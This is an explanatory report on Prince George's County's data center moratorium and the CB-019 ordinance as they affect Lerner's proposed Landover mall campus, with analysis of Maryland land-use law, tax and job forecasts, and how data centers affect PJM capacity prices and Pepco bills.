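The first version of the moratorium, Prince George's County Council's *CR-066-2026 A Resolution Concerning Temporary Moratorium on Data Centers* (2026), also covered permits, but it would only have delayed Lerner, which could still have applied under the old rules in July 2028 unless the council had replaced them by then. The adopted version appears to have left permits out, and Nature Forward warned that construction could begin during the moratorium.

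Lerner had announced neither a tenant nor a power connection, so it was unlikely to start building soon. But a permit and some visible construction could have given it a vested right, which legally protects a developer from later rule changes. Opponents therefore needed the council to change the law before Lerner began building.

### What the law changes

The council had "recently" closed a loophole in the 2021 law, and the campus would now need the council's approval, according to WCBM's *Landover data center project faces new hurdle* (2026), a 7News report the radio station republished on November 2. The report did not include a bill number, vote or effective date.

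The law is almost certainly Prince George's County Council's *CB-019-2026 An Ordinance Concerning Use Regulations* (2026), whose purpose is to repeal the exemption from detailed site plan review for qualified data centers. No other known bill fits the news report as well. Wanika Fisher's zoning proposal did not cover Landover's zone, and the other data center bill from March 2026 dealt with neighborhood meetings.

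Lerner could have applied for permits under the old rules until the law's effective date. The council can make a zoning law effective immediately, as it did in October 2025. Most of the zoning ordinances in a December 2025 notice from the Prince George's County Council took effect 46 or 48 days after the council passed them. On that schedule, a law passed in October 2026 would take effect between mid-November and mid-December.

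The 2021 law exempted data centers from two reviews, the conceptual site plan and the detailed site plan. CB-019 restores only the detailed site plan review. It keeps by-right approval, so the county's zoning still allows data centers in the same places as before.

The council's planning committee had put the bill on hold on April 2 and returned to it on September 17. By then, council chair Krystal Oriadha had added amendments about vested rights. She told the committee that no project, whenever it started, should benefit from the 2021 law, according to Red Tape Recordings' *Planning, Housing and Economic Development Committee* (2026), an automatic transcript of the meeting. Without such a provision, Lerner could have argued that the repeal applied only to new projects. The county's Office of Law found no legal obstacle to enacting the bill, and the Planning Board took no position on it.

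The table shows how the law changes Lerner's position at each step, assuming that the council kept Oriadha's amendments.

| Step | Before the law | After the law |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary plan of subdivision | Approved in March 2024 | Still approved |
| Detailed site plan | Exempt | Required |
| Final plat | Approved in October 2024 | Still approved, but a new layout could require changes |
| Grading and building permits | Lerner could apply once Braveboy's hold ended | Lerner needs a site plan first |

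### How the law and the moratorium work together

The new law also seems to bring Landover under the moratorium. According to Nature Forward, the moratorium blocks detailed site plans as well as subdivision plans. Now that Lerner needs a detailed site plan, the Planning Department apparently cannot process it until July 2028.

The council could end the moratorium early by passing comprehensive rules on where and how companies may build and run data centers. CB-019 is probably too narrow to do this, because it restores one review and sets no new standards for location, noise, water or power.

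If the moratorium runs its full length, Lerner could file a site plan in July 2028. Nature Forward puts the review at about four months, while the Maryland Tech Council's chart of the usual steps lists six to nine. The Planning Board would then decide between about November 2028 and April 2029, and an appeal to the council would add time. The delay might matter little to Lerner if the campus would still be waiting for a connection from Pepco then.

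### How hard approval would be

WCBM reported that Shayla Adams-Stafford, whose council district includes the mall site, has indicated that the new requirement could make it extremely difficult for the project to go ahead because of growing opposition. That is a reasonable political forecast. The council passed the law largely because of this project, and no member is known to have defended a data center at the mall since the 2025 protests.

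The law gives the council less freedom than her comment suggests. The Planning Board decides a detailed site plan first, and the council only reviews that decision. In *County Council of Prince George's County v. Zimmer Development Co.* (2015), Maryland's highest court held that the council may overturn the Board only if the decision lacks substantial evidence, is arbitrary or is otherwise illegal, so strong opposition from residents is not a ground for overturning it.

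The review is also limited in subject. The county's usual test is whether a plan reasonably meets the design standards without unreasonable cost and without making the site much less useful for its intended purpose. At Landover that purpose would be a data center, which the zoning allows. The Board could require taller screens, quieter equipment, wider buffers or a different layout, and those changes might make the campus smaller or more expensive, but it would have trouble refusing the campus outright for using too much electricity.

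According to the news report, the law requires the council's approval, so the final version may give the council a more direct role than it has with an ordinary site plan. A developer could challenge that role under *Zimmer*, which held that the council has only the land-use powers that state law gives it.

To be more certain of stopping the campus, the council would have to change what the zoning allows on the site. It could prohibit data centers there or require a special exception, as one task force recommendation would do.

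### The argument on the council

Oriadha told the committee in September that the 2021 law had "blindsided the community" and that CB-019 would correct a huge wrong. She said the 2021 law let data centers go straight to permits, although developers still needed a subdivision plan. She also suggested that politicians who take money from special interests pass laws like the 2021 one so that they can later deny having approved a project.

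No published evidence shows that the council wrote the 2021 law for Lerner. All eleven members sponsored it, and the county's economic development chief had described a typical project as costing a tenth as much as Landover. Oriadha's point about accountability is stronger, because under the law no elected official had to vote on the county's largest data center proposal.

The committee was sympathetic to her. Its five members were Oriadha, Adams-Stafford, Wala Blegay, Tom Dernoga and a council member named Olson. The BayNet reported that the first four had issued a joint statement in September 2025 noting that the 2021 law let the Planning Board approve the Landover campus without the council's review.

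Fisher made the main argument for reconsidering some data centers. At the council meeting on September 1, she said members should stay open-minded "so we're not left behind", according to WCBM. Her main reason was the budget. "I don't see where the money is coming from," she said, but added that a data center might not be the answer. She was not defending the mall site, since she had earlier told The Banner that data centers would have the best results away from densely populated places.

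Oriadha replied that companies were moving "so fast without understanding the consequences or preparing the infrastructure", and that nobody knew the long-term health effects. Fisher wanted the council to discuss specific sites and conditions, while Oriadha objected to the pace of the whole industry.

Fisher's bill was the only known draft of new rules for where data centers could go. Planning Department staff had warned in July that an earlier draft could worsen air quality and noise and did not match the task force's recommendations. The council does not appear to have passed Fisher's bill, and Adams-Stafford does not appear to have published the text of hers. CB-019 was easier to agree on because members who wanted strict rules and members who wanted a ban could both support more review.

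The council elected on November 3 takes office on December 7, so the majority had not changed as of December 5. It is uncertain how the new members will vote on data centers. Fisher, the most open advocate of lifting the moratorium, is leaving, but the new council will face the same budget problems. It could also repeal the October law as easily as the old council passed it.

### When a right vests in Maryland

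The October law cannot apply to Landover if Lerner already has a vested right to build under the old rules. Maryland developers get that right late in a project. In *Richmond Corp. v. Board of County Commissioners for Prince George's County* (1969), the state's highest court held that, to gain it, an owner must have any required permit and then use it on the land so that the neighborhood can see what the land is for.

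Earlier approvals do not count as permits. In *Rockville Fuel & Feed Co. v. City of Gaithersburg* (1972), a company had a special exception for a concrete plant but had not substantially begun to build it. The court ruled that the company had no vested right.

A permit and a token start are not enough either. The developer in *Prince George's County v. Sunrise Development* (1993) had a building permit and had done a little foundation work, but lost because a reasonable member of the public who looked at the site would not have recognized the work as the start of a building. Maryland courts also expect a developer to begin in good faith, intending to finish.

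Lerner fails this test on the known facts. It had not applied for further permits by the end of 2025, and there are no reports of construction since. The subdivision plan and final plat divide the land into lots, and the county's approval of a drainage concept is not a building permit. Spending money on engineers and lawyers does not by itself create a vested right. Clearing the old mall does not help Lerner either, because it came long before the project and did not look like the start of a data center.

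The result might be different in Virginia. Under its vested rights statute, an approved preliminary subdivision plat can be enough to vest the developer's rights if the developer diligently seeks final approval and spends substantial money in reliance on the preliminary approval. Lerner had its final plat seven months after its preliminary plan, so it would have had a much better case there.

Lerner has two other possible arguments. One relies on the county's transition rule for projects approved under the old zoning ordinance, if Landover was one of them. But the council wrote that rule and can generally narrow it for a project without a vested right. A court would look in the wording of Oriadha's amendments for a clear sign that the council meant to cover older approvals.

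The other argument is zoning estoppel, which can stop a government from enforcing a new rule against an owner who relied on the government's earlier actions in good faith and at great expense. Maryland's highest court recognized this defense in *Maryland Reclamation Associates v. Harford County* (2010), but the company in that case still lost. It had bought land for a rubble landfill after the county added the site to its waste plan, and the council then set size and buffer requirements that the site could not meet. Lerner's claim looks weaker because Lerner has controlled much of the mall site since the 1970s, so it did not buy that land in reliance on the 2024 approvals.

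### When a moratorium is lawful

The government may owe a property owner money even if a moratorium is lawful. The U.S. Constitution requires compensation when government takes private property, and a rule that restricts the property's use too severely can count as a taking.

The leading case on temporary bans is *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002). The agency had stopped nearly all building on environmentally sensitive land around Lake Tahoe for 32 months while it wrote a new plan. Owners argued that losing all use of their land, even temporarily, was automatically a taking. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed 6–3, reasoning that land keeps much of its value if the owner can build on it later, so courts must consider the whole situation.

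Courts do that by considering three main factors from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978): how much the rule costs the owner, how far it upsets the reasonable expectations on which the owner invested, and what kind of action the government took. The length of a moratorium also matters. The Supreme Court wrote in *Tahoe-Sierra* that one lasting more than a year should perhaps receive "special skepticism", but it did not set a limit.

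On these factors, the county's moratorium is fairly safe. It is eight months shorter than the Tahoe pause and stops only one kind of use. Lerner could still propose shops, offices or homes on the mall site, as it has before. The council also gave a conventional reason for the moratorium, which was that it expected to change the county's code and wanted time to do so.

Lerner's loss could still be large. Lerner received $2.5 million an acre for its Virginia data center site in 2022, and at that price the 87 acres in Landover would be worth about $218 million. The land is probably worth less without a power connection. Courts often reject takings claims even when a rule removes more than half of a property's value, but a loss in the tens of millions of dollars would give Lerner a reason to sue.

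Maryland's courts have been less tolerant when a pause leaves an owner with no use of the land. In *Maryland-National Capital Park and Planning Commission v. Chadwick* (1979), the state's highest court struck down a reservation of up to three years on land the government might later buy for a park. The owner could do almost nothing with the land in the meantime and received no compensation. Lerner, by contrast, has other uses for its site, and the county is not trying to buy it.

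The county's position would weaken if the council kept renewing the pause without writing rules. By July 2028 the pauses would span almost 34 months, with gaps, and the county can't say that it is still waiting for the task force's report, although the title of Braveboy's June 2026 order called the recommendations "forthcoming." Oriadha has said publicly that she wants a permanent ban, and a developer's lawyer could quote her to argue that the moratorium is really a ban. One member's motive would not prove what the whole council intended, but two years without new rules would make the argument more convincing.

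### Whether a resolution is enough

The council adopted the moratorium as a resolution, although the zoning rules it suspends are ordinances. Under the county's charter, a resolution can have the force of law if it is temporary or administrative. The moratorium is temporary because it ends after two years, and that is the council's best defense against a legal challenge.

A developer could reply that a council can't suspend an ordinance by resolution. Lawmakers normally have to change a law by the same procedure they used to pass it. In *Inlet Associates v. Assateague House Condominium Association* (1988), Maryland's highest court ruled against Ocean City because the city had acted by resolution where its charter required an ordinance. The objection is stronger in Prince George's County because zoning power there comes mainly from a state law, the Regional District Act, rather than the county's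 general home rule. That act sets its own procedures for changing zoning.

No Maryland appeals court appears to have decided whether a county can pause data centers this way. The council could remove the doubt by passing the moratorium again as an ordinance, with the notice and hearing that a zoning change requires.

Braveboy's permit hold was easier to challenge. An executive runs the permitting department but can't repeal the zoning ordinance, and staff usually have to issue a permit when an application meets every written standard. Lerner could have applied and then asked a court to order a decision, but it apparently never did.

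CB-019 avoids this problem because it is an ordinance. A challenge to the moratorium could therefore succeed without clearing the Landover campus to proceed. Lerner would still need a detailed site plan, but the county would have to start processing it.

Blegay predicted lawsuits in September 2025, but no lawsuit over the permit hold, the moratorium or the October law had been reported by early December 2026. Lerner does not appear to have responded publicly to the new law. A court would probably not hear a case until Lerner had applied for something and been refused, and the company has little reason to spend money on an application without a tenant. If Lerner waits, however, it risks suing too late. In the Harford County landfill dispute, appeals courts threw out a jury's 2018 award of about $45 million to the plaintiff for that reason.

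### The project's status in December 2026

The Landover campus is delayed, but nobody has formally canceled it. In the headline of a November 7 story, NPR credited Taylor Frazier McCollum, who started the petition against the campus, with helping to "block" it, but a caption with the same story described what would happen "if the project is built". On November 2, WCBM had more accurately described the project as "not officially dead".

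It is fair to call the project "blocked" if that means Lerner can't lawfully start building now. Once the October law is in effect, Lerner can't get a building permit without a site plan, and the moratorium apparently keeps the county from reviewing one. Lerner still has its land, its subdivision approvals and zoning that allows a data center. It has not withdrawn the project or announced another use for the site.

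Opponents also want the council to close off that route. Beth Landry of the Chesapeake Climate Action Network, an environmental group, told 7News that the campus should have to meet any new building standards the county adopts before the moratorium ends. The October law does not guarantee this. The council has not yet written those standards and could exempt older projects, as Loudoun and Fairfax Counties did.

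## Tax revenue and jobs

### The county's budget

The main argument for data centers in Prince George's County is that the county needs the tax revenue. Streetcar Suburbs News reported a $147 million operating deficit for fiscal 2026 (July 2025 through June 2026). Nine months earlier, the county's budget advisory committee had forecast a $127.6 million shortfall for the same year in its *Spending Affordability Committee Report* (2025).

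These figures are forecasts of what would happen if the county did nothing. The county has to balance its budget each year, so it closes the gap with spending cuts or unexpected revenue. The forecasts can also change quickly. In October 2025 the Prince George's County Spending Affordability Committee (2025) expected a gap of $91.6 million in fiscal 2027, and three months later the committee (2026) expected $58.3 million. In March, County Executive Aisha Braveboy announced a "zero-budget deficit", according to Streetcar Suburbs News, and the council then adopted a budget without raising taxes.

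By October 2026, however, the county faced a projected $151 million deficit for the next fiscal year, Hogan (2026) reported for The Banner in *Prince George's County faces projected $151 million deficit*. The causes included mandatory school spending, employee pay and the state's own deficit. The school system expects a shortfall of $75 million to $100 million in the same year, according to Umeh (2026) in *Prince George's County Public Schools weighs spending cuts amid budget shortfall*. The two figures may overlap because the county pays for part of the school budget.

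Federal job cuts are the largest new threat to revenue. About 73,000 county residents work for the federal government, and a consultant estimated that residents had lost nearly 6,000 federal jobs by the end of March 2025. The county loses about $3.2 million a year in income tax for every 1,000 such jobs lost, or about $19 million for 6,000. The effect was slow to appear, partly because many departing workers stayed on the payroll until September 2025. In January 2026, the Spending Affordability Committee expected income tax revenue to fall from $947 million in fiscal 2026 to $889.5 million in fiscal 2027.

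The closure of the Six Flags amusement park and the Washington Commanders' planned move have affected the budget less so far. Six Flags closed in the fall of 2025, and the committee lowered its tax forecasts only slightly as a result. NPR reported that the Commanders plan to move from their stadium near the Landover site back to Washington, but they have not left yet.

### The two forecasts

Lerner projected that the Landover campus would generate $53.5 million a year in local tax revenue, about 36 percent of the $147 million deficit and about 1 percent of the county's general fund of nearly $5 billion. Lerner does not appear to have published its calculations, and it has an interest in a high estimate.

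A project booklet gave a much lower figure of $13.7 million a year, or about 9 percent of the deficit, according to The Daily Record. Neither news report explains the difference. The lower figure could include only the first buildings or only some of the taxes, but the $53.5 million figure is hard to rely on until Lerner explains the difference.

The other forecast comes from *The Economic & Fiscal Impacts of Data Center Development* (2025), by the Baltimore consulting firm Sage Policy Group. The Maryland Tech Council, a trade association, commissioned it with three construction unions (IBEW Local 26, Steamfitters Local 602 and Plumbers Local 5), according to the council's *New Study*. WTOP's *What's at stake as Prince George's County ponders data centers?* pointed out that all three unions could gain work from data centers. Unlike Lerner, Sage published most of its assumptions.

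Sage modeled a hypothetical 300-megawatt data center with 800,000 square feet of floor space and no specific location. It forecast $19.9 million a year in revenue for the county, or about $66,000 per megawatt. At that rate, Landover's 820 megawatts would bring in about $54 million a year, almost exactly Lerner's figure.

The match is weak confirmation because it depends on scaling by megawatts. Sage's hypothetical building is about the size of one of Landover's five buildings but uses nearly twice as much power. Scaling by floor space instead gives about $102 million a year. In 2021, David Iannucci, then the county's economic development chief, told council members that a $500 million data center could generate about $66 million in property taxes over ten years. Scaling his estimate to a $5 billion campus gives about $66 million a year.

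Lerner and Sage would also have used the same county tax rates. The county taxes land and buildings at 1 percent of their assessed value, and Lerner's $53.5 million is 1.07 percent of its planned $5 billion investment. Lerner may have done little more than multiply the investment by the tax rate. This is a guess, but it would explain the figure as well as an elaborate model would.

### Which taxes produce the money

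Nearly all of Sage's $19.9 million comes from two property taxes. The tax on land and buildings (real property) would bring in $8.0 million, based on construction costs of $720 million and a total assessed value of $800 million. The tax on equipment such as servers (business personal property) would bring in $11.8 million. Workers' income taxes would add about $100,000. A separate $5.9 million a year would go to the Maryland-National Capital Park and Planning Commission.

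The equipment figure may be too low for an AI data center that pays the full tax. Sage's numbers imply a tax rate of about $2.50 per $100 of value and equipment worth about $475 million, or $1.6 million per megawatt. New AI servers usually cost more than $20 million per megawatt.

Sage also left out the county's energy tax, which the committee expects to raise $96.5 million in fiscal 2027, mostly from electricity. The Landover campus could add tens of millions of dollars a year if it paid the tax on ordinary terms, because it would use so much electricity. But the county might offer a large customer different terms, and neither Sage nor Lerner has published an estimate.

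However, Maryland counts taxable property as local wealth when it divides up school aid, so a much larger tax base could reduce the county's share of that aid. Sage did not subtract anything for this possible loss.

Sage's estimate of $16.6 million a year for the state is less reliable. It includes $9.5 million from a charge of $0.00062 per kilowatt-hour, but a 300-megawatt data center running nonstop would owe only about $1.6 million at that rate. The county forecast doesn't depend on this number.

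### The tax breaks

Maryland exempted qualifying data center equipment from its sales tax in 2020. The Maryland General Assembly's *Sales and Use Tax and Personal Property Tax* (2020) also let counties reduce or eliminate their own property tax on the equipment. The state exemption can last up to 10 years, or 20 if the company invests at least $250 million, according to the Sales Tax Institute.

The sales tax exemption costs the county nothing directly, because Maryland counties do not collect sales tax. But at its 6 percent rate, the state forgoes $60 million on every $1 billion of exempt equipment. The true loss is smaller, because some companies would have bought the equipment elsewhere without the exemption, and Virginia offers a similar one. The state's loss still matters to the county, whose deficit comes partly from costs the state has passed down.

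The county's own tax break could cost it far more. Prince George's County Council's *Qualified Data Centers* (2020) allows a reduced equipment assessment for 15 years if a project invests at least $200 million and creates 15 jobs. Sage's $19.9 million forecast does not account for this break. The table applies the largest reductions to that forecast and to a Landover campus that generates the same amount per megawatt.

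| Period | Largest cut in equipment assessment | 300 MW center, per year | Landover campus, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years 1–5 | 100% | $8.1 million | $22 million |
| Years 6–10 | 50% | $14.0 million | $38 million |
| Years 11–15 | 25% | $17.0 million | $46 million |
| After year 15 | None | $19.9 million | $54 million |

Over 15 years, the full tax break would cost the county about $280 million of the $816 million it would otherwise collect from Landover. The county does not have to grant the break, and officials must first find that the data center would benefit tax revenue and the economy overall and serve the public interest. No agreement for Landover has been reported. Before anyone uses the $53.5 million figure in a budget argument, the county should say whether it would give part of that money back.

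### What Loudoun County shows

Loudoun County, Virginia, is good evidence that data centers can pay large amounts of tax. It budgeted more than $670 million for fiscal 2025 from the tax on data centers' computer equipment alone, according to Brendel. Prince George's County expects $89 million in fiscal 2027 from its equipment tax on all businesses.

Loudoun County collected about $670 million in tax on data center equipment, or about $3.4 million for each of its nearly 200 data centers. Loudoun also taxes equipment more heavily than Prince George's County. MuniCap (2023), a consultant that compared rates for a data center project in Frederick County, put Loudoun's rate at $4.20 per $100 of value. Sage's figures imply a rate of about $2.50 in Prince George's County, which would therefore need about $27 billion of taxable equipment to collect the same amount, compared with about $16 billion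 in Loudoun.

The Prince George's County Data Center Task Force reported hearing from a real estate executive that Maryland lags Virginia in cost and delivery times, and that developers look for sites of 250 to 300 acres. The Landover site is 87 acres. Loudoun also had years to build the network connections that attract more data centers, while Prince George's County would compete for companies that can already go to Loudoun.

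In its own work for the Tech Council, Sage forecast that a Frederick County campus with nearly $30 billion of investment would bring the county only $41 million a year in revenue, according to Conduit Street (2023). Lerner expects more from a campus costing a sixth as much. Local tax rules probably account for much of the gap, since Frederick County did not then tax business equipment as Prince George's County does.

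Kelly Schulz, the Tech Council's chief executive, told WTOP that "nobody, of course, wants to be Loudoun County" and that there were better ways to develop the industry. A county that wants fewer data centers than Loudoun should expect much less tax revenue from them.

### Jobs

Sage's figure of 4,807 construction-phase jobs counts a job once for each year it lasts. Spread over the two-plus years of construction, it averages fewer than 2,400 jobs at a time, including jobs in restaurants, hospitals and other businesses where workers and suppliers spend money. The construction work itself accounts for 3,365 of the total, or fewer than 1,700 jobs at a time. That is consistent with the estimate of up to 1,800 workers that Andrew Mason, a labor superintendent at an electrical contractor, gave the task force.

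Scaling the construction figure up to Landover would be risky. In Sage Policy Group's *The Economic Impact of a Data Center Development in Calvert County* (2026), twice as much direct construction spending supported only 12 percent more direct jobs, possibly because more of the Calvert money would go to expensive equipment.

Few of the jobs are permanent. Sage assumed one permanent employee for every 8,000 square feet, or 100 in all, with average pay and benefits of nearly $100,000. Mason's estimate was 75 to 100. At Sage's ratio, the whole Landover campus would have about 510 permanent jobs. Council member Wala Blegay's prediction of a "handful" was therefore too low, but 510 is still a small number for an 87-acre, $5 billion campus. County residents hold about a third of the jobs in the county, so perhaps 170 of the positions would go to them.

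Sage also estimated 209 indirect jobs across Maryland, for a total of 309. The indirect figure comes from a model of how companies and workers spend money, so it is less certain than the figure for jobs inside the building.

Unions and business groups answer that temporary construction jobs are still good jobs. Sage put average pay and benefits for the construction workers at about $72,000 a year, and Mason said union members from the county were already commuting to data center projects in Prince William County, Virginia. The argument is strong for those workers, because an electrician's career consists of temporary projects and a steady supply of them close to home is valuable. One campus would provide that for only a few years, so the argument depends on the county approving several.

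A data center would replace much more of the county's lost tax revenue than of its lost jobs. Sage's hypothetical center would employ only 100 people, but the $19.9 million a year in taxes from it would equal the income tax from about 6,200 federal jobs, slightly more than residents had reportedly lost by March 2025.

### Equipment that loses value

Task force member Staci Hartwell called data centers "now thinking" that could become obsolete. Part of this risk falls on the county, because it taxes equipment at its current value. Suppose the taxable value of servers falls each year by 30 percent of their purchase price, down to a minimum of 10 percent. At a tax rate of $2.50 per $100, the tax on $1 billion of new servers would be $25 million in the first year, $17.5 million in the second, $10 million in the third, and $2.5 million in the fourth.

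Sage treated the revenue as permanent, which assumes that the tenant keeps replacing its equipment. Large operators usually do, because old chips become expensive to run. If the computers left, the owner would still owe real property tax on the building, although an empty data center would be worth less. The county's tax break makes the revenue depend more on replacement, because the break is largest in the first five years. The county could exempt a whole generation of servers while they were worth the most, then collect tax on whatever the tenant bought next.

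Some residents also worried that nearby homes would lose value. In the industry's reply, *Strong Economy. Strong Communities* (2026), the Maryland Tech Council cites a George Mason University study that found higher average prices for Northern Virginia homes closer to data centers. The study is useful evidence against a general collapse in prices, but it does not show that data centers raised them, because both homes and data centers may cluster in places with good roads and rising land values.

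### Other uses of the mall site

Hartwell wanted something like Ridge Square, a development of homes, shops and restaurants in northwest Washington. Such a development would give residents places to go and would probably employ more people than a data center, but it would have trouble matching the property tax. Sage calculated that its hypothetical data center would pay more real property tax than 1,800 median-priced county homes. If the tax scales with megawatts, the Landover campus would pay as much as about 4,900 homes, or more than 50 homes per acre of the site, before counting any equipment tax. New residents would also pay income tax, but they would need schools and other services.

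Nobody is known to be ready to build the alternative, and Lerner's earlier plans for the site came to nothing. Lerner's economic case is strong if the only other option is more years of vacant land. If the council could attract a mixed development within a few years, the decision would be much closer, and residents might reasonably accept less tax revenue for a better neighborhood.

### What a two-year delay costs

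The county would not lose $107 million, two years of Lerner's projected revenue, during the moratorium. Lerner planned to start construction in 2026 or 2027, and Sage allowed more than two years for a single building of similar size. The campus could not have been finished in time to help close the $151 million gap in fiscal 2028.

If the five buildings had opened one a year from 2029, each paying $10.7 million a year, a two-year delay would cost the county $10.7 million in 2029, about $21 million a year from 2030 through 2033, and $10.7 million in 2034. The total would not reach $107 million until 2034. If Lerner received the largest tax break, the delay would cost about $44 million over the early years. At the booklet's figure of $13.7 million a year, the delay would cost about $27 million.

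These estimates assume that the campus could have opened in 2029 without the moratorium. If Pepco could not have connected the campus until 2031, the moratorium might cost the county little or nothing.

The larger risk is that a company will give up on the county altogether, as business groups warned when they asked for a shorter pause. If a tenant chose Virginia instead, the county would lose all of the tax revenue from that project, not just two years of it. Lerner had no known tenant for the Landover site, so that loss remains hypothetical there.

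## Electricity bills and Maryland's rules

A data center can generate tax revenue for a county and still raise its residents' electricity bills. Prince George's County has no hyperscale data centers, but data centers elsewhere on the regional grid already cost a typical county household roughly $10 a month. A county moratorium can't remove that cost, though it can prevent some local ones. State and federal regulators decide who pays for the rest.

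### The parts of a Pepco bill

Pepco delivers electricity to most of the county. The table shows what a household using 900 kilowatt-hours a month would pay, about $200 before taxes and smaller charges. It uses the October and November 2026 rates in *Potomac Electric Power Company (Pepco)*, by the Maryland Office of People's Counsel, the state agency that represents residential customers.

| Part of the bill | Monthly cost | How a data center can raise it | Main regulator |
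|---|---|---|---|
| Energy and other supply costs | $94 | Expensive power plants run more often | Federal |
| Capacity | $20 | The price of keeping every plant available goes up | Federal |
| Transmission | $19 | The region needs more high-voltage lines | Federal |
| Distribution | $51 | Pepco builds substations and local lines | State |
| EmPOWER, an energy-saving program | $19 | No direct effect | State |

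The $20 for capacity is an estimate, because capacity is part of the supply charge. In a July presentation to a civic group, the head of the office calculated that higher capacity prices had added $17.68 a month to a Pepco household's bill since the year that ended in May 2025 (Lapp, 2026). Capacity was cheap before the increase, so the full charge is probably only a few dollars more than $17.68.

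Some recent increases have little or nothing to do with data centers. The EmPOWER charge rose by $6.15 a month in January 2026, partly to pay off an old debt, according to the Maryland Office of People's Counsel's *Why is my summer Pepco bill so high?*. In August, state regulators approved an increase in Pepco's distribution rates that they expected to add about $3.94 a month.

### Energy

PJM, which operates the regional grid, generally runs the cheapest power plants first and turns to more expensive ones as demand rises. The most expensive plant it needs in a given hour largely sets the price for all of them. Data centers use power day and night, so PJM needs the expensive plants more often.

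Energy is the largest part of the wholesale cost of power, and its cost per megawatt-hour rose 47.7 percent between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, according to the *Market Monitor Report* (2026) from Monitoring Analytics, the independent company that checks PJM's markets for problems. Total electricity use rose only 2.5 percent over the same period. Data centers probably don't explain most of the cost increase, although a small rise in demand can have a large effect when the spare plants are expensive. January accounted for a third of the six months' wholesale costs, which points to winter weather and fuel prices.

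Joseph Bowring, the president of Monitoring Analytics, says data centers have also raised energy prices, according to Utility Dive's *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* (2026). His company's main estimate of the costs caused by data centers covers only capacity, so the size of their effect on energy prices is unclear.

### How the capacity auction works

PJM pays power plants to be available when demand is highest, in addition to what they earn by selling electricity. It buys this capacity at auction for a "delivery year" that runs from June through May. It normally holds the auction three years ahead, but held the latest one, in July 2026, only about 23 months ahead.

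PJM starts with a forecast of peak demand, which includes demand from data centers that are not yet built. It then adds a reserve in case of extreme weather or breakdowns. Plant owners offer capacity at a price, and PJM accepts the cheapest offers first. Every accepted plant receives the price at which supply meets PJM's demand, even if its owner offered to take much less. Utilities and other electricity suppliers pass the cost on to their customers.

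A fairly small amount of new demand can therefore cost everyone money. If PJM has to accept a more expensive plant, it pays every other plant the higher price too. PJM bought 138,318 megawatts in July, so each extra dollar in the daily price per megawatt adds about $50 million a year.

The table combines prices from PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026) with Monitoring Analytics' figures for the data centers in PJM's forecasts.

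| Delivery year | Price per megawatt per day | Total | Data centers in the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | $2.2 billion | Not listed |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | $14.7 billion | 7,927 MW |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 | $16.1 billion | 11,993 MW |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 | $16.4 billion | 17,071 MW |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 | $16.4 billion | 21,470 MW |

Data centers were only part of the reason for the ninefold jump in 2025/26. That year, PJM also changed how it counts the dependable output of power plants and bought 8 percent less capacity than the year before.

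Since then, a cap that PJM worked out with the region's governors and federal regulators has held prices down. The July price was at the cap everywhere, including Pepco's area. PJM estimated that without the cap, the price in most of the region would have been $554.72. Even at $325, PJM was 6,831 megawatts short of its target, a gap about eight times the Landover campus's maximum demand. The shortfall won't necessarily cause blackouts, but PJM (2026) said it would have to operate with slimmer reserves and more risk.

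High prices are supposed to attract new power plants but have so far attracted few. New plants and expansions supplied only 525 megawatts of the capacity PJM bought in July. Owners can hardly build a large plant in 23 months, and the cap may also discourage them.

### How much of the price is due to data centers

Monitoring Analytics attributed $6.3 billion of the July auction's $16.4 billion, or 38 percent, to data centers. Over the last four auctions, it attributed $29.4 billion, or 46 percent, to them. Both estimates include existing and forecast data centers.

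The share was more than half in the first two of those auctions combined. It then fell even though the forecast included far more data centers, probably because the cap limits how much data centers can raise the price.

The estimate depends on treating data centers as the extra demand, but removing any other large group of customers would also have lowered the price. Singling out data centers is still reasonable because PJM attributes most of the latest growth in its forecast to large new customers. Households do not pay the whole $6.3 billion, because businesses of every kind, including data centers that are already open, share the cost. PJM also notes that some customers are protected from auction prices because their suppliers own power plants or have long-term contracts.

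For the first half of 2026, Monitoring Analytics put the effect of data centers at $11.11 per megawatt-hour. For a household using 900 kilowatt-hours a month, that would be about $10 a month, or about 5 percent of its bill. This is a regional average, so the amount for a Pepco household could be somewhat different. It would be more than half of the $17.68 increase that Lapp calculated, so data centers are a major cause of the higher capacity charge but not the only one.

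PJM has already set prices through May 2029 at about the same level, so the capacity charge on Pepco bills will probably not change much before then. The cap covers one more auction, planned for December 9, 2026. If prices later rose to the $554.72 in PJM's simulation, a Pepco household's bill would go up by about $14 a month.

### Transmission and distribution

Transmission lines carry power over long distances. PJM plans the main regional lines and divides their cost among its member utilities. It assigns part of the cost based on each area's share of demand and part based on a model of which areas use each line.

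In a May speech at PJM's annual meeting, Lapp (2026) said $22 billion of projects from three recent rounds of planning were overwhelmingly for data center growth. Maryland's share is $2 billion, of which its customers will pay $1.6 billion over the next ten years. Bloomberg's *AI Push to Add $1.6 Billion to Maryland Power Bills, State Says* (2026) described this as a cost to homeowners, but Lapp's figure is for Maryland customers, which would include businesses.

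The model of who uses each line accounts for about two-thirds of Maryland's $2 billion. The method makes sense if the people who use a line should pay for it. Lapp objects that nobody would have needed many of these lines without data centers, most of which are in other states. PJM could answer that Maryland imports much of its power and gets a more reliable grid from new lines. Still, Maryland's customers also carry a risk they did not create, which is that the data centers never open.

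Some of the transmission lines for Virginia's data centers will be in Maryland. The Maryland Office of People's Counsel reported that Baltimore Gas and Electric asked in 2025 for financial incentives to build an estimated $634 million of transmission in the state. The projects would meet reliability needs associated with data centers in Northern Virginia.

Distribution is the local network of substations, poles and wires. A hyperscale campus needs its own substations, and probably stronger lines to reach them. If Pepco built these and the campus never opened, other customers could have to pay for them unless the developer had agreed to cover the cost.

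The Maryland Public Service Commission, which regulates utilities, can refuse to let Pepco pass such costs on. It did so for a multimillion-dollar substation investment in one rate case, according to the Office of Governor Wes Moore's *Governor Moore Praises Public Service Commission Ruling*. So far, there is little sign that data centers have caused Pepco's distribution increases, which the Office of People's Counsel attributes to the utility's heavy spending on equipment in general.

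### What a county pause can change

When the moratorium passed, council chair Krystal Oriadha told Inside Climate News, "The grid doesn't know what jurisdiction you're in." She was right about the costs of capacity and regional transmission. The July auction fixed capacity prices until ten months after the moratorium is due to end, and PJM has already assigned the cost of the transmission lines.

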